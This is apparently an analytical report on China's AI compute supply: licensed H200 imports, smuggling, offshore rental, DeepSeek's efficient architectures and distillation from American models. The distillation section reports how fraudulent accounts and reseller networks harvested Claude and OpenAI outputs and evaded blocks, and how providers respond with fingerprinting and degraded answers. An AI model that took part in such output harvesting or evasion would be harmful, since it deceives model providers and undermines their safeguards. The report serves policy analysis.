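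This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all of those for $3.3 billion, it would have received less than $5,500 for each, while it could not make enough chips for its other customers. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, perhaps because it still owns them. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to Reuters' questions about it.

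Even fewer chips have reached the mainland. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which would total 30,000 to 60,000 if "several" means three to six. Others said that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries. The mainland total is probably between 30,000 and 100,000, which would be at most 4% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese users.

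Even 10,000 H200s are useful to a single developer. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training in about 19 days. A training run as large as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take about four months.

### Nvidia's halt in November 2026

Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

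Politics may have played a part in Nvidia's decision to halt H200 sales to China. BIS had announced its rule on offshore rental the day before. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China, had resigned as chief executive the previous week while facing allegations about his private life. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes his departure partly to an affair with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

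But Nvidia also had good commercial reasons to stop. In August it had told investors that Hopper shipments were lowering its profit margin and that it expected supply to remain short until at least early 2028. Its forecasts already excluded data-centre chip sales to China. Each H200 also uses scarce high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia could put into a newer, more profitable chip. Beijing was blocking large imports as well, so Nvidia would have needed little pressure from Washington to stop.

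Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. He may well try to resume sales, but he can't make Beijing accept the chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would "double down on compliance" to avoid looking too close to China.

The halt matters less for the chips in Hong Kong, because they have already left the United States. If their licences allow it, Beijing could let them in at short notice.

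### What 600,000 H200s would add

An H200 has the same peak throughput as an H100, so the Hong Kong shipment equals 600,000 H100e. That is about two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output and a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China early in the year.

| | 600,000 H200s | Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| Computing power (H100e) | 600,000 | 880,000 |
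| Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 2.9 | up to 3.9 |

The bandwidth figure for Huawei assumes that every 950DT is the larger version. Even so, the H200s would supply about three quarters as much bandwidth as the Huawei chips, with 40% as many chips. Training is also easier on fewer, more powerful chips, and developers could run their existing Nvidia software.

The H200, a Hopper chip, is a generation behind Blackwell, but using it raises developers' costs more than it limits what they can train. The Institute for Progress found that Hopper chips could train comparable models for about 50% more than Blackwell chips. That would add $50 million to a $100 million training run. The increase would matter more to a start-up than to Tencent, whose capital spending averaged more than $130 million a day in its latest quarter.

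Prices in China suggest that developers would readily buy the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or $112,000 per H100e), about three times its price a year earlier. If a Huawei 950DT sold for $20,000 before its reported 60% price rise, it now costs about $64,000 per H100e. Part of the difference is the cost of the rest of the Nvidia server, but some buyers are clearly willing to pay a large premium for Nvidia.

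The chips are losing value during the delay. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing so fast that a fixed stock of chips loses almost a tenth of its share of the total every month.

### Should Beijing let them in?

Foreign chips would help Chinese model developers immediately, but they could also take customers from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic chipmakers, which need the revenue to pay for new designs and factories. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion. Huawei's entire 2026 output would bring in about $30 billion if an average Ascend chip sold for $20,000.

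Chinese chipmakers also need demanding customers, and a laboratory with enough H200s has little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software. Lutnick gave Beijing another reason for suspicion in July 2025, when he said publicly that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

Events since then have strengthened the argument that American supply is unreliable. Washington blocked the H20, began licensing it again three months later and then permitted the H200, which Nvidia stopped shipping within a year. A company that had planned its next data centre around H200s would now need another chip. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, told Kok and colleagues that China could not depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.

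Trivium nonetheless calls the refusal of H200s a "huge mistake". Its analysts argue that China cannot build a chip industry "by starving its only customers". A developer without enough chips can't serve more users, so it earns less and has less to spend on domestic chips later.

The disagreement is largely over whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or chips to sell. In 2026 they are short of chips. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. The September price rises also suggest a shortage. An H200 that enters China this winter would mostly do work for which no Ascend chip was available, so Huawei would lose few sales.

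Beijing's case for limiting H200 imports is stronger for the years after that. H200s bought now could still be taking up space in data centres in 2028, when CXMT may be making enough memory for Huawei to look for more customers. Allowing them in now could therefore reduce Huawei's sales later. But Chinese developers are losing ground now, and future demand for Ascend chips depends partly on how well those developers do.

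The compromise Beijing offered in July, a limited number of H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, makes sense because it uses the imported chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst. But mainland deliveries appear to be well below even the 200,000 chips that officials were reportedly considering.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research warns that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether. She puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 at 55%, higher than the roughly 40% that Bernstein's figures imply. Much of the supply gap had probably opened before November 2026, because Nvidia sold almost no H20s after April 2025.

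### Three million graphics cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. Reuters put the total list price at more than $35 billion, over ten times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China.

If the card stays below the American limit of 4,800 TPP, it has at most 30% of an H100's TPP. Three million cards would then equal at most 900,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's 2026 output. Graphics cards usually have slower memory than AI chips and lack Nvidia's fastest links, so they would be much more useful for inference than for large training runs.

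Nvidia may not fill all of these orders. Beijing could also object to the cards, since they would compete for the inference work it wants to keep for Chinese chips. How it treats them should show how far it is prepared to protect Huawei while developers are short of compute.

### How much smuggling adds

Estimates of smuggled compute vary widely because nobody records the final sale. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 312,000 H100e. The two medians add up to ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk appears to have used the CNAS median for 2024, along with its uncertainty. The high end of ChinaTalk's range is seven times the low end.

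Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e, and the electricity-based estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies well over a million. A total between half a million and a million H100e seems most likely. Even ChinaTalk's lower median is more than four times the largest plausible number of licensed H200s on the mainland.

However, smuggling is becoming a very expensive way to build large clusters. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a server with Blackwell chips. If the server holds eight B300s, the chips alone would cost $320,000 at the price Epoch AI assumes for legal buyers. At the unofficial price, 100,000 B300s would cost about $37 billion, three times Tencent's total capital investment last quarter. A developer could still afford a few thousand, which may be enough for one good model.

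### Megaspeed, Supermicro and DeepSeek

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, quickly became a big buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had gone to China.

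The Megaspeed case shows why some of the estimates overlap. The company's chips count as offshore compute if they stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers, a rental that was legal at the time, but as smuggled chips if they went on to China. An analyst who does not know where they are may count them twice or leave them out.

The alleged plot at Supermicro involves even more money, $2.6 billion according to American prosecutors. That would buy 65,000 B300s at $40,000 each, equivalent to about 160,000 H100s by 8-bit operations. This is an upper limit, because servers contain other costly parts and the accused may not have delivered everything. News of the case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, so another large discovery could move it as much.

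The allegation against DeepSeek involves only thousands of chips. Nvidia dismissed The Information's initial report on smuggled chips as far-fetched, but promised to follow up any tips. Two months after that report, in February 2026, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia.

Five thousand B300s could have repeated V4 Pro's pre-training in about two weeks, so the allegation is plausible in scale. But V4 Pro's existence doesn't prove it. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until October 2023, and an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Ten thousand H800s could have done the same run in about 19 days. Chips rented abroad would have worked too.

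### Enforcement since 2025

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that were worth about $390 million and that officials thought might contain Nvidia chips. On 8 December, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

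At $30,000 each, that network's chips would number about 5,000, roughly 1% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling. The Supermicro prosecution concerns a much larger share, but a conviction won't bring back chips already running in China. Prosecutors can mainly make future shipments riskier and more expensive.

The price of an H200 server tripled in the year to October 2026. Stricter enforcement may explain part of the rise, but demand was also growing quickly and Beijing was holding back legal supply. The prices therefore don't show that fewer chips are getting through.

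The November rule could reduce smuggling more directly, because chips now need a licence even to reach Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. According to Ho, at least two of Nvidia's server partners have already suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Keeping chips out of the region prevents them from being smuggled on to Shenzhen, but also denies them to legitimate customers in Malaysia.

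## Efficient methods and copying from stronger models

On average, the leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, yet the best Chinese models trail by only months. Much of the reason is that Chinese developers use methods that need less computation or memory for a given result, and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Without these techniques, the same chips would probably have produced noticeably weaker models.

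### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model like V4 Pro, the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. The number of active parameters, which are those in the shared layers and the few experts that each token passes through, determines how much arithmetic the model does for each token.

The dimensions given in *DeepSeek-V4* are enough to work out both numbers for V4 Pro. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or 66 million in all. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 specialised experts and one shared expert that every token uses. The experts therefore contain

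385 × 66 million × 61 ≈ 1.55 trillion

parameters, nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion. In each layer, a token goes to six specialised experts and the shared one, so it uses

7 × 66 million × 61 ≈ 28 billion

expert parameters. The attention layers and other common parts add about 21 billion, which makes 49 billion active parameters, or 3% of the total.

If every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters, pre-training would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. With every chip DeepSeek is thought to have, that would have taken about two and a half months, compared with a little over two days for the real run. This comparison overstates the benefit of the design, since a model that used all its parameters for every token would also be better. The design does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so it suits chips like Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's 950DT, which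 have a lot of memory for their speed.

DeepSeek had already used this approach in V3, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. It reported that the final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the V3 paper that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of building the model.

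### Sparse attention and low-precision numbers

When a language model writes a token, its attention layers compare that token with earlier ones to find what is relevant. With standard attention, a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Long texts therefore take up a lot of HBM, which China is short of.

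V4 Pro reduces both costs by alternating two kinds of layer. The first merges every four tokens into a single entry, scores the entries with a quick 4-bit calculation and runs full attention on only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. The second merges every 128 tokens into an entry and runs attention on all the entries. Both also include the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. After a million tokens, the main attention calculation covers about 1,150 entries in the first kind of layer and 7,900 in the second, instead of a million.

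| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Operations per token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8–16 billion | – | about 2% |

The percentages are for a text of a million tokens, relative to V3.2, which already had a form of sparse attention. The advantage disappears on a short question, where V4 Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

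Shorter numbers also save memory. V4 Pro stores its specialised experts as 4-bit numbers, which take up about 0.8 terabytes instead of the 1.6 they would need as 8-bit numbers. This doesn't make the model faster yet, because current hardware multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek went further five months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading and 16 billion while writing, with another 196 billion in a separate lookup memory. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million-token conversation occupies 0.9 gigabytes of HBM, a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. DeepSeek found that, before post-training, the model was about as good as V4 Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training on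 45 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half as many as V4 Pro.

These are DeepSeek's own evaluations. Small models still do worse than larger ones in some areas. V4-Flash came within two points of V4 Pro on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but scored 30% on a test of factual recall, compared with 55% for V4 Pro. DeepSeek also acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

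### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says Chinese developers made attention about ten times more efficient because they had less compute, while American developers at first just used more chips. DeepSeek's record fits this explanation. But American developers publish little about the design of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they lack an equivalent of the attention method in DeepSeek's V4 or have never described it.

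Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that efficient methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some methods also save more compute at larger scale, which favours whoever trains the largest models. OpenAI and Google, which were not short of chips, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models.

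Any advantage from better methods is also temporary if rivals can adopt them. If effective compute is chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, a developer with a tenth of a rival's chips and methods three times as efficient is behind by a factor of 3.3. Once the rival adopts the same methods, the gap returns to a factor of ten. DeepSeek speeds this up by publishing its methods, but it also uses methods that others have published. It trained V4 with the Muon optimiser, and it based V4.1-Flash's way of reading input with less compute on a design called YOCO.

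A follower might still save compute by skipping experiments that the leaders had to run, but the evidence for this is thin. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that both used less than half of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share was high enough to fit the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's wasn't.

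Open models probably help developers with less compute more than open methods do. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, unnamed people explain that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese companies improve it through post-training. A company that starts from V4 Pro avoids a pre-training run that would occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for two days. The same run would occupy an average leading American company's chips for little more than an hour. American companies also benefit from open models, but they save much less compute relative to what they have. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American companies have built products on Chinese open models.

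Chip scarcity has probably influenced what Chinese developers work on, especially reducing memory use and the computation needed for long texts, more than how fast they make discoveries overall. This work helps them serve customers despite having few chips, but it is less likely to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power for training.

### How distillation works

In the technical form of distillation, developers train a new model to match a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token. DeepSeek does this with its own models, training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then using their probabilities to combine their abilities in V4. V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a specialist model supplies that many probabilities at every step.

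Customers of Claude or ChatGPT get the text but not the model's full probabilities for each token. A rival can therefore only train its model to predict that text, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as a kind of synthetic data. The text contains much less information per token than the probabilities would, but it can still be very good training material, particularly when it sets out the steps of a solution.

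Rivals can also use a stronger model to grade their own model's answers or to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much ability a model can pass to others through text alone. Epoch AI compared R1 with several Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 84% and R1 scored 97%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of training, which is roughly 1/8,000 of the text used to pre-train V4 Pro.

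Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it must account for only some of that reduction.

Copied text transfers knowledge less reliably than style or problem-solving steps, and it can't replace practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, describes copied text as mostly a starting point. The biggest gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a developer needs its own chips for that.

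### Why copying can't produce a lead

Developers can copy only existing models that they can access. They can start collecting text from a new model almost immediately after its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But the developer then has to train on the text it collected, and a full new training run might take three months. Meanwhile, the American company continues to improve its models and may not have released its best one.

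A Chinese developer could still overtake American developers by starting with text copied from their models and doing better reinforcement learning, or by combining the strengths of several American models. Its lead would then come from its own training, and it would no longer have a stronger model to copy in the areas where it was ahead.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic published the most detailed evidence of copying in February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the developers using internet addresses, payment patterns and technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts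 asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to suggest replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

These numbers suggest very different degrees of dependence. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that average length, DeepSeek would have obtained just over 1 billion, a small amount for distillation. But DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies or used accounts that Anthropic missed.

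In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the online journal Just Security. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the broadest accusation that month. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies put the total distilled at billions of tokens. That could matter a great deal in post-training but is tiny next to the tens of trillions used in pre-training, so "core" seems too strong for the whole development process.

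Some of the agencies' details also don't fit the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models months after R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2. Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the agencies claim, but Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Its outputs could have helped in the last stages of training, but hardly in pre-training.

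None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has since denied that K3's performance came from copying. China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited self-reliance in science and technology. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

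Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of copying, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. But Anthropic's evidence is specific, and a bare denial is not enough to rebut it. Large-scale copying very probably took place, but it is far less certain how much it improved the resulting models.

### Tighter policing since September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which Chinese researchers say that, under the new safeguards, GPT-6 and Claude Fable models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. Such a fingerprint could help a company show that a rival had trained on its outputs. That same month, the security agencies had recommended subtly altering responses.

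Giving suspected copiers weaker answers makes copying less useful without telling them they have been detected, but it risks giving honest customers a worse product too. According to the agencies, Chinese developers already check the quality of the answers they receive and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those from ordinary customers.

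Martindale thinks it is fairly easy to stop Chinese developers from copying American models directly, but not to stop them from buying other people's conversations with those models. Chinese developers could also pay human experts to write training material. The Zyphra author thinks China has enough of these experts and that developers copy mainly because it is much cheaper. Losing access to American outputs would therefore slow Chinese developers and raise their expenses, but they could still get some of the same material in other ways.

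The law may not currently help American companies much. Distillation through fraudulent accounts breaks their terms of service, but Anthropic asks Congress in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, to make clear that the practice is illegal.

### The nine-month estimate

Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly estimated in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag is probably based on the same estimate.

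DeepSeek's researchers are in a good position to judge because they know how much copied material they use, and the estimate does not flatter their company. However, the estimate reached the public through The Information's account of internal discussions, and neither the calculation nor the number of researchers who agreed with it is public. The estimate also assumes that copying stops altogether, which seems unlikely while resellers and markets for conversations exist.

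The estimate's starting lag of three to six months may be too low. DeepSeek's paper gave the same range for V4 Pro's reasoning ability, but CAISI put the model's overall lag at eight months. The expected increase of three to six months is therefore more useful than the total of nine. That increase is plausible because distillation appears to reduce the compute needed several-fold but doesn't replace a developer's own training. However, the estimate is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect.

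It also leaves out the rental restrictions that BIS announced a month later. Anthropic's essay suggests that the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months if China lost access to both chips and distillation. But Anthropic was arguing for those restrictions and didn't show how it arrived at the range.

### Separating compute, methods and copying

DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. Outsiders can observe only the final result, so they can't tell how much of that reduction came from copying stronger models and how much from better methods. If copying cut the compute by a factor of three, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.3, but if copying didn't reduce it at all, they account for the full factor of seven.

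tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The homegrown part includes domestic chips, talent and data, while the American part includes smuggled chips and distillation. The division is useful for deciding which policies might work, but one training run can draw on everything at once. A developer might use a Chinese method on rented Nvidia chips, with practice tasks written by Claude. Copying itself also takes compute, because training on a billion copied answers requires chips.

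Data is especially hard to classify. DeepSeek reports no new algorithms in V4.1-Flash's post-training and credits the changes to automated production of data and practice tasks. Data would count as a better method if it came from DeepSeek's own models and as copying if it came from an American model, even though both kinds could raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Web pages also contain a lot of AI-written text, so a model can pick up Claude's habits even if its developer never tried to copy Claude.

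The clearest test of how much copying helps would be to train the same model twice, with and without outputs from American models. Only the developer could do this, and it would have to use scarce compute on a model it expected to be worse. The tighter policing of copying might have provided a rougher test, but the restrictions on rented chips followed within about ten weeks. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either change could be the cause.

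## What the sources add up to if one is cut off

If Chinese developers lost all their offshore compute, the American lead in compute would grow from about 8-fold to about 12-fold, judging by Pilz and Khan's counts. The leading Chinese labs would probably fall further behind than the national figure suggests, because they rent foreign chips for the work that domestic chips do worst.

### How the sources support each other

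Chinese AI companies usually train models on rented Nvidia chips abroad and run inference on chips in China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia. Chinese limits on exporting user data encourage this split.

The split is less clear-cut in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written before DeepSeek released its software for Ascend chips, found that Western hardware still served most of DeepSeek's tokens.

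A lab that trains a popular model also needs inference chips to serve it. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, demand brought it close to the limit of its servers, and it stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

Foreign companies take on some of this load. Cloud companies abroad can run open-weight Chinese models on their own American chips (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). This spreads Chinese models without using Chinese compute, but the developer earns nothing unless the host agrees to share revenue.

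### Where they compete

The sources draw on the same engineers, because code that runs fast on Nvidia chips has to be rewritten for Huawei's Ascend chips. Few people can do this well, and while they do it, they aren't improving the next model. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

The sources also compete for money. A start-up can lease a cluster abroad for a few months, but it has to pay in full for chips it buys at home and may wait a year for delivery. Every lease also takes a possible customer from a Chinese chipmaker. Alibaba both rents Nvidia chips and owns the chip designer T-Head.

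If Chinese companies lost access to computing abroad, they would have to split their chips in China between training models and serving customers. For example, a company might train on 100 units of compute abroad and serve customers with 100 units at home. If it lost the units abroad and wanted to keep half its training capacity, it would have to move 50 units at home from serving customers to training.

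### Removing the offshore chips

Pilz and Khan's figures imply that Chinese users have 2.0 to 2.5 million B300e in total, including 670,000 offshore. If the total is T and all the offshore compute disappears, the American lead by user becomes

8.1 × T / (T − 670,000).

This gives 12.2 for a total of 2.0 million and 11.1 for 2.5 million. Anthropic's May essay cites a separate estimate of roughly 11 times if Washington further restricts Chinese access to American compute.

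The calculation makes four assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

- All the offshore compute disappears at once. If half of it survives through licences or hidden ownership, the lead rises only to between 9 and 10 times.
- Nobody in the United States takes over the chips. If American users rented all of them, the lead would be 11 to 13 times.
- Chinese developers find no replacement. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, though the government could change that.
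- A B300e in China is as useful as one abroad. Suppose domestic chips provide half the compute inside China and do a quarter less work than their ratings suggest. With a total of 2.0 million, the lead is then about 9 times before the cut-off and 14 times after it.

The national ratio may understate the loss to individual frontier developers. If the average top-five Chinese developer has half its compute offshore, losing that half would increase its American counterpart's compute advantage from about 10 times to about 20 times. The offshore share isn't known, but reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot suggest it is higher for frontier developers than for Chinese users as a whole.

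### Removing the other sources

The same test works for the other sources if ChinaTalk's shares from early 2026 still roughly hold.

| Source removed | US lead if all its chips vanished | What a cut-off would really stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore compute | 12.7 times | Existing clusters and new ones |
| Domestic chips | 11.9 times | New chips |
| Legal imports | 9.7 times | New chips |
| Smuggled chips | 9.6 times | New chips |

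The last column matters more than the ratios because offshore compute is the only source that Chinese developers could lose within weeks. The owner of a cluster in Johor can end the lease, but nobody can take back an H800 that is already running in Beijing.

A stop to imports would take years to have its full effect. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. It estimates that chips remain useful for frontier training for about four years. The last Hopper-generation H800s that Chinese companies bought legally will reach that age in autumn 2027.

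The offshore figure also leaves out growth that Chinese developers were counting on. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews relayed a forecast that their offshore compute would rise from 1 million H100e that year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase of 1.8 million H100e would have been twice the compute of all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

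*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the compute projected to be installed in the United States in 2030 with all the compute projected to be available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. The paper models two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chipmakers.

Under the first policy, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then falls. Under the second policy, the administration and Congress enforce limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The lead doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, and after that it depends mainly on Chinese factories.

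| US lead in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Access through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Controls enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium's doubling is larger than the rise in the removal test because the policy also stops smuggling and H200 sales, and because the American total keeps growing in 2027.

If the American total is the same in every case, the table also shows how dependent Chinese firms would become. With weak domestic growth, a lead of 5 times instead of 17 means that they have 3.4 times as much compute as they would under strict controls. About 70% of their compute would then exist only because Washington allowed it. (Some of it would probably stand in American data centres, where Rhodium's measure counts it on both sides.)

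The strong-growth case under strict controls looks very optimistic. If Chinese compute in 2027 is 1 and American compute is 12, and the American total doubles every year until 2030, it reaches 96, an increase of 84. For the American lead to fall to 5 times, Chinese compute would have to reach 19.2, so China would have to add about 22% as much compute as the United States adds. For a lead of 17 times, it would have to add between 5% and 6% as much. A different American growth rate would hardly change these percentages.

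Chinese chipmakers are producing 5% to 7% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. They would need to keep roughly that share to hold the American lead at 17 times, and to triple or quadruple it to cut the lead to 5 times. But Epoch AI forecasts that chips with Chinese HBM would provide only about 1.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Nvidia's output differs from American additions, since other countries buy Nvidia chips and Google and Amazon make their own, but the difference is too small to make the strong-growth case plausible. The lead could even exceed 17 times unless some foreign chips still get through.

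Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely not commit fully to either policy, because it will fear Chinese retaliation and influence within the White House will keep changing. Developers then wouldn't know whether their access might last a year or a month, which is a serious problem for anyone deciding where to build a cluster.

Direct chip sales could narrow the American compute lead faster than cloud access could. The Institute for Progress calculated that selling Nvidia's B30A chip to China would have cut the American lead in new compute for 2026 from 31 times to less than 4 times. A B30A cluster would have cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same performance. The institute's ratios cover only the compute added in one year, so they vary much more than Rhodium's.

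### Who runs short first

Start-ups that rent computing for their next training run will probably be the first affected by a cut-off. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese start-ups as short of both chips and capital. Moonshot has already dropped its Indonesian deal, and it has no large cloud business or chip subsidiary to rely on instead. It may still have time on existing leases, but each new model will be harder to train.

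ByteDance has the most compute to lose, but it also has far more money than Moonshot and more chips in China. It could therefore protect its main training project by cutting less urgent work. It might cut experiments first, and outsiders wouldn't notice until a later model turned out worse than expected.

Tencent has already said its next Hunyuan model will take longer to train. DeepSeek may be the least exposed of the leading developers, if reports about its chips in Inner Mongolia are right and its planned Ascend cluster arrives on time.

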